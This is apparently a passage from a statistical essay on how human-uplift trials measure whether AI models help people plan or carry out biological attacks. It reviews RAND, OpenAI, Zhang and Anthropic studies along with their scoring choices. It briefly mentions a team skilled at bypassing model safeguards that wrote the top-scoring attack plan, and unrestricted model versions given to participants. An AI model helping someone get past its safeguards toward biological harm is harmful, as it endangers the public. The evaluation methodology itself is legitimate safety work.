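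One way to avoid this limit is to use odds, the share of successes divided by the share of failures, which have no upper bound. If the average scores are treated as success rates, the odds were 0.63 ÷ 0.37 = 1.70 with Claude Opus 4 and 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 5.1. An organiser could describe the same two averages as a 2.5-fold rise in score or a five-fold rise in odds, and would need to choose between these measures before seeing the data.

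### Low baselines in Zhang and colleagues' study

The opposite distortion occurs when the control arm scores close to zero, because dividing by a small number makes any gain look large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks, and participants had between 1.5 and 13 hours for each task.

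Ten novices, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI access and internet only. Another 47 novices, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. Each person in this second group worked under only one of the two conditions. People with AI access could use several models, all now old, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

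After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times the control level. The published 4.16 looks like an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way and the two accuracies give an odds ratio of about 4. The odds ratio is only modestly higher than the ratio of accuracies here because both accuracies are low, and the gap would be much larger on easier tasks.

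Zhang and colleagues found a larger ratio than the Claude Opus 4 trial did (3.4 against 2.53) but less than a third of the gain in points (12 against 38). Ranking the two studies by ratio therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by points. Neither comparison shows which models were more dangerous, because the tasks and participants were different.

The overall figure also combines very different results. Zhang and colleagues reported these average scores for four of the tasks in both conditions, and the other columns are calculated from them.

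| Task | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

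The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's gated virology test, has the highest ratio, although scores on the coding task rose by nearly three times as many points. Random guessing on a question with five true-or-false statements would be right 3.1% of the time, so part of the control group's 5.1% may be luck. Subtracting 3.1 points from both groups would raise the ratio from 5.4 to about 12. Because such a small correction more than doubles the ratio, it is a poor basis for a threshold.

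Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Participants with AI were closer to the correct set on every test of this type and at every interim check.

The AI group scored slightly lower than the control group on Long-Form Virology, a long design problem, but the difference was not statistically significant. The organisers had given both groups the main published paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore only had to read the paper instead of searching for information, which would explain the control group's high score. The total score also hid that the AI group did better on one of the six parts and the control group on three. For the last part, the organisers had to leave three of the ten criteria out of the human scores because a section was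 missing from the instructions. It would be unwise to conclude from this result that models give no help with long tasks.

About fifteen people attempted another coding task, and both groups scored zero. If seven of those people had AI access, their failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on VCT (27.7% against 22.2%) and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% against 31.0%), but scored lower on a molecular biology test (25.3% against 32.5%). Some of the novices' advantage may have come from extra time, since they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

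### RAND's 2024 planning study

Before any of these trials, RAND tested whether AI models available in summer 2023 helped teams plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. The main comparison used twelve teams of three people, eight with a model and four with only the internet. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

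Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological score *B* and its operational score *O*:

viability = √(*B* × *O*).

Multiplicative scoring falls between additive and gated scoring. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88, but its viability score was 2.37. The penalty for the weak half is limited because the lowest possible score is 1, so the product can never be zero.

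The average viability was 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, and no plan was satisfactory. The twelve teams' plans ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, so the viability scale had room for differences in both directions. A count of satisfactory plans would have had a floor effect, because every team would have scored zero and the study could not have shown that some were much closer to a satisfactory plan than others.

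The steps of the scale were also uneven. A plan with only minor flaws that needed "minimal adjustment" scored 6, while one that needed "moderate adaptation" scored 7. Averaging the scores treats a move from 6 to 7 as equal to any other one-point improvement, even though the descriptions suggest that the plan scoring 7 might need more work.

The scores of three extra teams varied widely with their members' skills. Two teams that had a model but little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest results. A team of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. But only four experts assessed that plan, and it did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would have put it in second place, behind a plan that scored 5.11. Chat logs and interviews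 also suggested that the team succeeded by reading academic papers carefully, with very little help from the model. A count of outstanding plans would still have credited that success to the AI arm.

Mouton and colleagues report that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. Their published figures imply that this is the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of that size. For 80% power, the true effect would have needed to be about 1.4 points.

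Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the study and a similar experiment were too limited to settle the question and were more useful as guides to future research. Anthropic later contrasted the RAND result with its own 2025 trial, which had a similar design but found a large difference, and attributed the change to better models. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in participants, time limits and scoring. RAND's finding is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are three years old.

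### Saturated biology tests

Researchers call a test saturated when models score too high for it to separate them, or too high for it to show that a model falls short of some standard. The difference between these two conditions matters for VCT. In May 2025, Anthropic considered VCT saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had exceeded the threshold, which was the experts' average. That same year, Ho and Berg considered two of three biology benchmarks largely saturated, with VCT the exception.

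A model that scores 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has outscored the experts and can no longer be ruled out as a concern for scoring below them, but most of the scale is still above it. VCT can remain useful in an uplift trial after it stops being useful as a threshold for models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI averaged only 27.7%, which left them plenty of room to improve.

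Developers sometimes keep using a saturated test. Anthropic's June system card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), still included VCT among the evaluations for the CB-1 threshold, a year after Anthropic had declared the test saturated. When Anthropic left its computational biology tasks out of the Claude Mythos Preview assessment, it gave a reason other than saturation.

*Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview evaluations, describes the model as the first assessed under a revised policy that places less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. This reduces how much one saturated test can distort the decision, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they can no longer compare a published score with a published limit.

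People using a model can score much lower than the model does alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could use several models averaged 25.3%. That gap may close as people learn to rely on models more, or simply paste in the whole question. The AI arm's scores would then approach whatever ceiling the model had reached, and the trial would add little to an automated test.

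### Pilot tests and a spread of difficulty

The easiest precaution is to try the tasks on a few people without AI before fixing the outcome or the threshold. To observe a five-fold rise, a trial needs a control average well below 20%, because five times 20% is full marks, which the AI arm is unlikely to earn. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, even the internet-only participants did well, and Anthropic treated the result as a reason to co-sponsor a larger laboratory study.

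Small pilots are better at detecting ceiling effects than floor effects, because a handful of participants will often produce no completions even when the task is possible. Pilot results also go out of date as models improve, since a task that suited the previous model may be too easy with the next one. If researchers make a hard task easier, it may no longer resemble the threat.

Organisers can instead include items at several levels of difficulty. In the normal-distribution example, the success rate on a step that requires skill one standard deviation above the control average would rise from 16% to 50%. A trial with 75 people per arm would easily detect that rise, while results on the full task would show almost no difference. Mouton and colleagues similarly suggested splitting their two broad scores into narrower ones, since two plans could both score 4.00 for very different reasons.

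As with partial credit, the rise on the easier step predicts a rise from 0.13% to 2.3% on the full task only if AI helps as much with the hardest parts.

### Statistical models for the ends of a scale

An item response model uses the whole pattern of passes and failures to estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance that a person with ability *θ* passes an item with difficulty *b* is

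*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

Ability has no upper or lower limit in this model, so a gain at the bottom of the scale can count as much as a gain in the middle. A fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of passing every item by the same factor. If that factor is 4.16, a pass rate of 50% in the control arm rises to 81%, a rate of 5% rises to 18%, and a rate of 0.1% rises to only 0.4%.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, the odds ratios for the four tasks range from 0.8 to 17.5. These figures are approximate because the coding scores may include partial credit, but the spread is too wide for a single gain in ability to describe all the tasks well. The models seem to have helped much more with some kinds of work than with others, and the limits of the scale do not account for that difference.

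Items that everyone fails or everyone passes are a more basic problem. They give no information about the size of the difference between arms, because any sufficiently extreme item difficulty fits the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in a related analysis of how participants worked and wrote, rather than how accurate they were. When every answer in a category was the same, they switched to a method that pulls extreme estimates towards zero. The resulting estimate is usable, but it depends partly on how strongly the method pulls. No such method could recover a difference on the coding task where both groups scored zero.

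Censored-data models instead treat a score at the top of the scale as "at least this much" and estimate how far people would have gone on a longer scale. Suppose 16% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm score full marks. If underlying skill is normally distributed with the same spread in both arms, the control average is one standard deviation below the maximum and the AI average is a quarter of a standard deviation below it. AI access has therefore raised skill by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Organisers can use the same idea for time limits, treating a person who has not finished after eight weeks as needing more than eight weeks.

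The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond the end of the scale, which no participant's score can confirm. If nearly everyone scores at the limit, the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption. The correction also makes sense only when there is something beyond the limit to measure, such as further skill that a perfect score on an easy test may conceal. But estimating how badly someone failed the full task does not change the number of people who succeeded.

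## Group averages, cut-offs and quantiles

Once every participant has a score, researchers have to summarize each arm's scores. Suppose a trial has 20 people per arm and scores them from 0 to 100, where 100 means completing the task. Everyone in the control arm scores 50. In the AI arm, 18 people score 45 and two score 100.

| Summary | Control arm | AI arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50.5 | +0.5 |
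| Median | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Mean of the top half | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Best score | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| People with full marks | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Two people completed the task, but a reader given only the means or only the medians would not learn this. The means suggest that the model made no difference, and the medians suggest that it slightly hindered participants.

### Why two successes prove little

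The result also doesn't show that the model caused the two successes. Suppose two of the 40 participants would have completed the task in either arm. Random assignment would put both in the AI arm 24% of the time. This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and it is far above the usual 5% limit. With no completions in the control arm, the AI arm would need five for the p-value to fall below 5%.

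No test that treats higher scores as evidence of uplift, however sophisticated, can give a p-value below 0.24, because the other 18 people in the AI arm have the lowest scores in the trial. Counting full marks reveals a pattern that the mean hides, but establishing that the pattern is real would take more participants.

The Mann-Whitney test, a common alternative to comparing means, is misleading here. It ranks all 40 scores and checks whether one arm tends to rank higher. If we pair every AI participant with every control participant, the AI participant scores higher in only 10% of pairs. By this test, the AI arm therefore did worse, with a p-value below one in a million. That describes most participants correctly, but the result would be the same if the two completers had scored only 51. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that using ranks makes tests more powerful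 when some scores are extreme, but works poorly when many people score zero and the rest vary widely. Scores on a very difficult biology task could easily follow that second pattern.

Because rubric scores have limits, a rise in the average sets a minimum on the share of people who gained. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) points out that when outcomes have no limit, an average effect does not show whether a few people benefited or nearly everyone did. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the average rose from 25% to 63%. Nobody can gain more than 100 points, so at least 38% of people must have gained something, if we take those averages as exact. In the constructed trial, nobody could gain more than 50 points, so a true rise of 0.5 points in the average would require only 1% of people to gain.

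### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

In January 2024, the choice of statistics led to a public dispute. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a written trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four arms of about 25 people. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and lost some time to its refusals.

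OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each participant did one task for each stage. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the rubrics. An expert graded the answers without knowing which arm they came from, and a second expert confirmed the grades.

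The accuracy score ran from 1 to 10 and measured whether an answer included all the key steps, with 10 meaning the participant had successfully completed the task. The completeness score used the same scale and measured whether the answer included the details needed to carry out those steps. OpenAI also recorded innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks, but saw no clear differences in these.

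Accuracy scoring was partly gated, so participants who missed a preliminary step earned nothing for more advanced steps in the same category. Walsh observed that somebody who made an early mistake but got everything else right would score about the same as somebody who got nothing right.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Mean completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. OpenAI cautioned that the completeness gains might only reflect the length of AI-assisted answers, since people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find.

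OpenAI tested the differences with one-sided t-tests for each measure, task and group, and repeated the analysis with Mann-Whitney tests. It applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit false positives. None of the differences was significant after this correction. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested no other measure.

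The correction makes effects hard to detect with 25 participants per arm. If OpenAI corrected for every combination of the five measures, five tasks and two groups, it ran 50 tests, and each needed a p-value below 0.001. A true effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing such a test, compared with about 0.7 for a single uncorrected test.

OpenAI also recognised that mean accuracy could not show how many people had reached a worrying level. It counted the participants who scored 8 or more on each task and compared the arms with Barnard's exact test, another method for small counts. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. OpenAI then counted how many of the five tasks each participant had reached the cut-off on. Among experts, GPT-4 had a moderately large effect on this count, but it was again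 not significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results.

OpenAI defined success as a score of 10. Outside the ideation task, too few people scored 9 or 10 for an analysis at those levels to be useful. The published cut-off therefore included people who came fairly close to success, and the study provided very little evidence about actual successes.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It also acknowledged that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while false negatives are the greater concern in a test meant to give early warning of danger.

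### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, responded that the study gave plenty of reason for concern. His main objection was to the Bonferroni correction. He argued that it is useful when researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting. OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it with a single comparison of total accuracy.

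Marcus is largely right about this. When a trial has several outcomes, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes combining them into one test statistic as the simplest solution, and says that Bonferroni-based methods tend to be more conservative. A correction would still make sense for finding out which tasks the model helped with. But Marcus chose his preferred test after OpenAI had published the results, which weakens his argument. OpenAI could equally have treated completeness, or the number of high scores, as the main outcome. Marcus recommended a larger follow-up with experts and a single preregistered test, which would remove this problem.

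He also argued that a non-significant result from such small groups does not show that the model has no effect. OpenAI did not claim otherwise, and called its findings inconclusive. But "at most a mild uplift" sounds like an upper limit, and a non-significant result does not establish one without a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude larger effects.

Marcus thought the cut-off of 8 was arbitrary, but he also found evidence of uplift in the results it produced. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so their results were linked, whereas coin tosses are independent. If the AI arm happened to get the stronger experts, it would probably lead on every task. In the extreme case where whichever arm leads on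 one task leads on all of them, the AI arm has a 1 in 2 chance of leading on all five. The true probability is between 1 in 32 and 1 in 2, depending on how consistent people were across tasks.

Marcus's most striking example was the formulation task, where one of 25 experts scored at least 8 without GPT-4 and four of 25 did with it. He described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed. But he picked out the task after seeing the results, the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test is 0.17, and a ratio based on one person in the control arm is very unstable. The scores also covered only one stage, and by OpenAI's definition scoring at least 8 did not necessarily mean success even at that stage.

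Marcus argued more broadly that a single malicious expert who succeeds could do enormous harm. This is a good reason to examine the highest scores, but it does not support his proposed test, because a significant rise in total accuracy could have come from people moving from 3 to 4.

### The cost of a cut-off

Medical researchers have debated cut-offs for decades. In a "responder analysis", they choose a threshold on a continuous scale, such as losing 5% of body weight, and compare the share of patients in each group who reach it. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how much larger a trial must be when it uses a cut-off. They assumed that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The figures are the number of people needed in each group for 90% power. The position of each cut-off is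 its distance above the midpoint between the two group means.

| True difference in means | Comparing means | Cut-off at the midpoint | Cut-off 1 standard deviation above | Cut-off 2 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 526 | 827 | 1,204 | 4,053 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 133 | 197 | 689 |
| 1.0 | 21 | 34 | 53 | 200 |

Even the best cut-off requires about 60% more people. This agrees with Altman and Royston (2006), who note in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a variable at its median reduces power as much as discarding a third of the data. High cut-offs, which matter most in a study of dangerous capabilities, lose the most power.

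The loss occurs because a cut-off treats people with very different results as identical. Snapinn and Jiang point out that a 5% threshold for weight loss puts patients who lost 4.9% and 5.1% in different groups, though their results are practically the same. A patient who lost 20% counts the same as the one who lost 5.1%. In OpenAI's study, with a cut-off of 8, an expert who improved from 2 to 7 would have added nothing to the count, while one who improved from 7 to 8 would have added one.

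The choice of threshold can also determine the finding. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, which discusses Alzheimer's trials, argues that one threshold for a meaningful change is unlikely to suit every patient and setting. Altman and Royston say that researchers should never try several cut-offs and report the one with the smallest p-value, because this exaggerates the difference between groups and produces false positives. OpenAI described its results at other cut-offs, so readers could see that the finding at 8 did not depend on that exact number.

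However, the table assumes that the treatment moves everybody by the same amount. If a model helps a few people greatly and slightly hinders the rest, a cut-off can be much more powerful than a comparison of means. Suppose the pattern in the constructed trial held for people in general, with AI access raising 10% of scores to 100 and lowering the rest to 45. Detecting the difference in the share of people with full marks with 80% power would take about 80 people per arm, while detecting the half-point difference in means would take about 8,500. Snapinn and Jiang accept that such cases exist, but warn that they are hard to interpret because the treatment seems to help some people and harm others.

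Their objection is weaker when the threshold marks a real change in what happens next. Their example is a test value that decides whether a patient goes into hospital or has surgery. The equivalent in an uplift trial is a cut-off that separates successful attempts from failed ones. Full marks for a completed task meet this standard, and so does passing every critical step, provided the rubric identifies those steps correctly. A score of 8 out of 10 meets it only if the organisers can show that people who score 8 usually go on to succeed.

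A trial can have several such thresholds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends well-defined measures of success at key points along a protocol. If each point marks a step that either works or does not, the organisers do not need to invent a pass mark to count how many people reached it.

When there is no natural threshold, Snapinn and Jiang recommend testing the original scores and then examining response rates at several cut-offs. They also suggest plotting the whole distribution for each group. For an uplift trial, this could be a graph of the share of each arm that reached each possible score. On such a graph of the constructed trial, the AI arm would be behind at scores from 46 to 50 and ahead at every score above 50.

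### Quantiles and the best performer

A quantile is a position in a ranked group. Half the group scores at or below the median, and 90% scores at or below the 90th percentile. A quantile difference is one arm's score at a given position minus the other arm's score at the same position. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes these differences as a systematic way to find effects concentrated in the tails.

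It gives an example from a study of a job-training programme, which raised average earnings by about $1,790. The estimated difference was zero at the 10th percentile, $1,040 at the median and $2,780 at the 90th percentile. The programme therefore seems to have raised earnings much more at the top of the distribution than at the bottom. But the largest estimate was also the least certain, with a standard error of $1,970 at the 90th percentile compared with $910 at the 75th. The estimate at the 10th percentile was zero because of a floor effect, since about 30% of people earned nothing.

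Small trials make the upper quantiles even less reliable. In the constructed trial, the AI arm is 5 points behind at the 90th percentile and 50 points ahead at the 95th, because exactly 18 of its 20 members scored 45. Some software estimates percentiles by drawing a line between neighbouring scores, which would put the AI arm half a point ahead at the 90th. An organiser could therefore conclude from the same scores that the AI arm was behind, slightly ahead or far ahead, depending on the percentile and the software used.

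Averaging the top performers in each arm is more stable. Zhang and colleagues plotted the mean of the top 50% beside the overall mean in their comparison of novices, experts and models. In the constructed trial, the gap between arms would be 6 points for the top 50%, compared with 0.5 for everyone. Two completers still make little difference to an average of ten people. Averaging a narrower group, such as the top 10%, would widen the gap to 50 points, but the result would depend entirely on those two people.

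The best score in each arm is the most extreme summary. Unlike the others, it tends to rise with the number of people in the arm, because a larger group has more chances to include someone exceptional. In RAND's planning study, eight of the twelve main teams had a model and four did not. If the model had made no difference, the best plan would still have come from a team with a model two-thirds of the time. With equal arms, the best participant would be in the AI arm half the time by chance, so comparing only the best scores gives very little evidence about whether the model helped. The best score can show what was possible with a model. Whether one success should trigger extra safeguards is a separate question, which depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

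### Whom did the model help?

Group averages, cut-offs and quantiles cannot identify which people succeeded because of the model, since each person normally takes part in only one arm of a trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 novices that used this design.

Zhang and colleagues' ten non-scientists alternated from task to task between working with and without AI. This makes the comparison fairer, because each person's general ability affects both sets of results. But it can't show whether a person who answered a question correctly with AI would have failed it without. Repeating the question would not settle this either, because people remember what they learned the first time.

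The same limit applies to quantiles. If the 95th percentile rises from 50 to 100, the people near the top of the AI arm may differ from those who would have been there without AI. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* explains that a difference in quantiles equals the corresponding quantile of individual effects if the treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged. It calls this assumption implausible in many settings, and in general no data can test it.

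### Bounds on the share enabled by AI

A trial can still bound the number of people the model could have enabled. Let *p*₀ be the share of people who would complete the task without AI, and *p*₁ the share who would complete it with AI. Everyone belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether they would complete the task without AI and whether they would complete it with AI.

| | Completes with AI | Fails with AI |
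|---|---|---|
| **Completes without AI** | Succeeds either way | Hindered |
| **Fails without AI** | Enabled | Fails either way |

The people who complete the task with AI are those who succeed either way plus those whom AI enables. The people who complete it without AI are those who succeed either way plus those whom AI hinders. Subtracting one from the other gives

share enabled − share hindered = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

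The share enabled must therefore be at least *p*₁ − *p*₀, and it cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed *p*₁, since everyone enabled completes the task with AI, or 1 − *p*₀, since everyone enabled fails without it. Together, these limits give

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share enabled ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or data.

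| Completing without AI | Completing with AI | Smallest share enabled | Largest share enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The equal results in the first row could mean that the model changed nothing, or that it enabled 5% of people to complete the task and caused a different 5% to fail. In the last row, which matches the constructed trial, the bounds are equal because nobody can complete the task without AI. When completion is rare without AI and more common with it, the gap between the bounds equals *p*₀. The uncertainty about individuals is therefore small for the very hard tasks that cause most concern, although a small trial can only estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁.

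Tian and Pearl show that the difference between the two completion rates equals the share of participants whose success AI enabled, if access to AI never turns a success into a failure. That is a strong assumption, because confident but wrong advice could mislead someone who would have succeeded alone. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly misunderstand this point, and that even a randomised trial cannot determine the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions.

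Some methods can also bound the number of participants affected when the outcome is a score. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, start from the usual randomization test, which reassigns people to arms at random many times and checks how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. They show that many such tests can reject the claim that a treatment raised nobody's outcome, even if its effects varied from person to person. They also extend the method to estimate the minimum number of people whose outcomes the treatment raised by more than a given amount.

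They applied it to a study of chromosome damage that compared 20 people exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who were not. Assuming that exposure was effectively random within this matched sample, they were 90% confident that benzene harmed at least 15 of the 40, though they could not identify any of them. In the constructed trial, the p-value is at least 0.24, so the method could not establish at 90% confidence that AI had raised even one person's score.

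Whether individual effects matter depends on the decision. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that a policymaker who must choose one treatment for everyone needs to know only the distribution of outcomes under each option. On this view, a developer deciding whether to release a model can compare *p*₁ with *p*₀ and ignore who belongs to which group. If both are 5%, releasing the model doesn't change the expected number of successes from a given number of attempts.

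That argument fails if the people who attempt the task outside the trial differ from those in it. Suppose half of a trial's participants are novices and half have laboratory experience. AI access raises completion from 0% to 10% among the novices, but lowers it from 10% to 0% among the experienced people, who trust bad advice over their own judgement. Overall completion is 5% in both arms. But if nine out of ten potential attackers are novices, the model would raise completion among attackers from 1% to 9%. Organisers can check for this if they record each participant's experience before the trial and report completion separately for each group.

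## Counts of critical failures

Completion rates are informative only if somebody completes the task. When nobody does, organisers can still count how many fatal mistakes each person made. They first list the errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Graders then mark every listed error as present or absent, and the participant's count is the number present. If a task has *k* critical steps, and *c*ᵢ is 1 for a pass at step *i* and 0 for a fail, the count is

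*F* = *k* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ).

A participant with no critical failures has a count of 0 and a gated score of 1. Everyone else gets a gated score of 0, but the count still distinguishes a participant with one critical failure from a participant with twelve. Minor faults don't add to the count. In the earlier example, Ada's count is 1 and Ben's is 0, so the count ranks them correctly, unlike the rubric total.

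### Anthropic's virology protocol trials

Anthropic has used this method in a series of written trials. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in bioweapons or biodefence had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Deloitte designed the task and the rubric, and according to the Future of Life Institute, it also graded the 2025 acquisition trial.

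For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an average score in the AI arm more than twice the control arm's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI arm, a quarter of the 18 possible. The AI arm scored 0.668, or 1.97 times the control average, about one percentage point short of the first threshold. It made 5.8 critical failures per person, so it did not reach the second either. Earlier groups had averaged 8.36 critical failures with Claude Opus 4 and 9.57 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic described both thresholds as highly conservative, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and said it might change them.

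In February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the benchmark from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, a tenth of the possible total, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. The Claude Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures and a score of 0.52. Anthropic also revised the Claude Opus 4.5 results to 5.6 critical failures and a score of 0.61, without explaining why. The Opus 4.6 group did worse on both measures, but it had three days for the task and the Opus 4.5 group had four.

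The trial for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates. Anthropic compared six people who had only the internet, ten who used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve who used Claude Mythos Preview. Each participant had 16 hours of working time. Anthropic also graded five automated runs, in which Claude Mythos Preview worked alone with extra tools.

| Group | People or runs | Days allowed | Mean score | Mean critical failures |
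|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (revised) | 10 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | – | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, automated | 5 | – | 0.68 | 4.0 |

The best protocols from the Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. The automated runs had between three and five.

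According to *Section 2*, the mean scores in Anthropic's figure range from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the automated runs. The automated runs thus earned about two-thirds of the available points without producing a workable protocol. An online summary titled *Claude Mythos Preview* reports an average of 11.6 critical failures for the internet-only group. If that figure is right, access to Claude Mythos Preview removed more than half of the critical failures.

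The number of critical failures can also fall while the average score barely changes. From the Claude Opus 4 group to the Claude Opus 4.6 group, the average protocol score rose by only 0.02, but the average number of critical failures, the errors that matter most, fell by 1.8.

The group using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, well above the new benchmark of 1.8, but low enough to have met the old one of 4.5. The new benchmark is easier to defend as a sign of real danger, because a group that averages more than four critical failures is not producing usable protocols. Anthropic also announced the new benchmark two months before the Claude Mythos Preview results appeared. Still, an early warning should go off before anybody succeeds, and the old benchmark would have done that.

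### After Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has also changed how it uses the trial. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used the trial as evidence about a higher threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. For Claude Mythos Preview, it listed the trial under known biological weapons, where the main concern is people with basic technical backgrounds. Biologists with doctoral training are more like the staff of a state programme than like people with basic technical backgrounds, who would probably make more errors.

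When Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May 2026, Anthropic judged from automated tests that it was no more capable in this area than Claude Mythos Preview, and carried over a conclusion from the earlier model's fuller assessment. The evaluations listed for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, no longer include the protocol trial. For known biological weapons, Anthropic listed only automated tests, though it kept a human trial about catastrophic scenarios. It probably dropped the protocol trial partly because it had decided to focus on tests for novel weapons, and already applied its safeguards against known weapons by default to new models at the public frontier, so a costly trial could no longer change that decision.

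Claude Opus 5 went through only automated biology tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that the decision about novel weapons depended heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some evaluations. Fixed lists of critical failures would at least make such judgements easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and the models described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the April figure of 4.3 describes what people could write with a model that several others have overtaken.

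### A mean count is still an average

Dividing the mean count of critical failures by the number of gates gives the average share of gates that people failed. With Claude Mythos Preview, that share was 4.3 ÷ 18, or 24%, so participants passed 76% of the gates on average. A mean count is therefore an additive score in which only the critical steps earn points. It excludes the less important steps that raise a rubric total, but averaging can still hide one person's flawless protocol among other people's failures.

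Suppose that all 18 gates are equally difficult and that failing one makes a person no more likely to fail another. If the mean count is *m*, the share of people with no critical failures is then

(1 − *m* ÷ 18)¹⁸.

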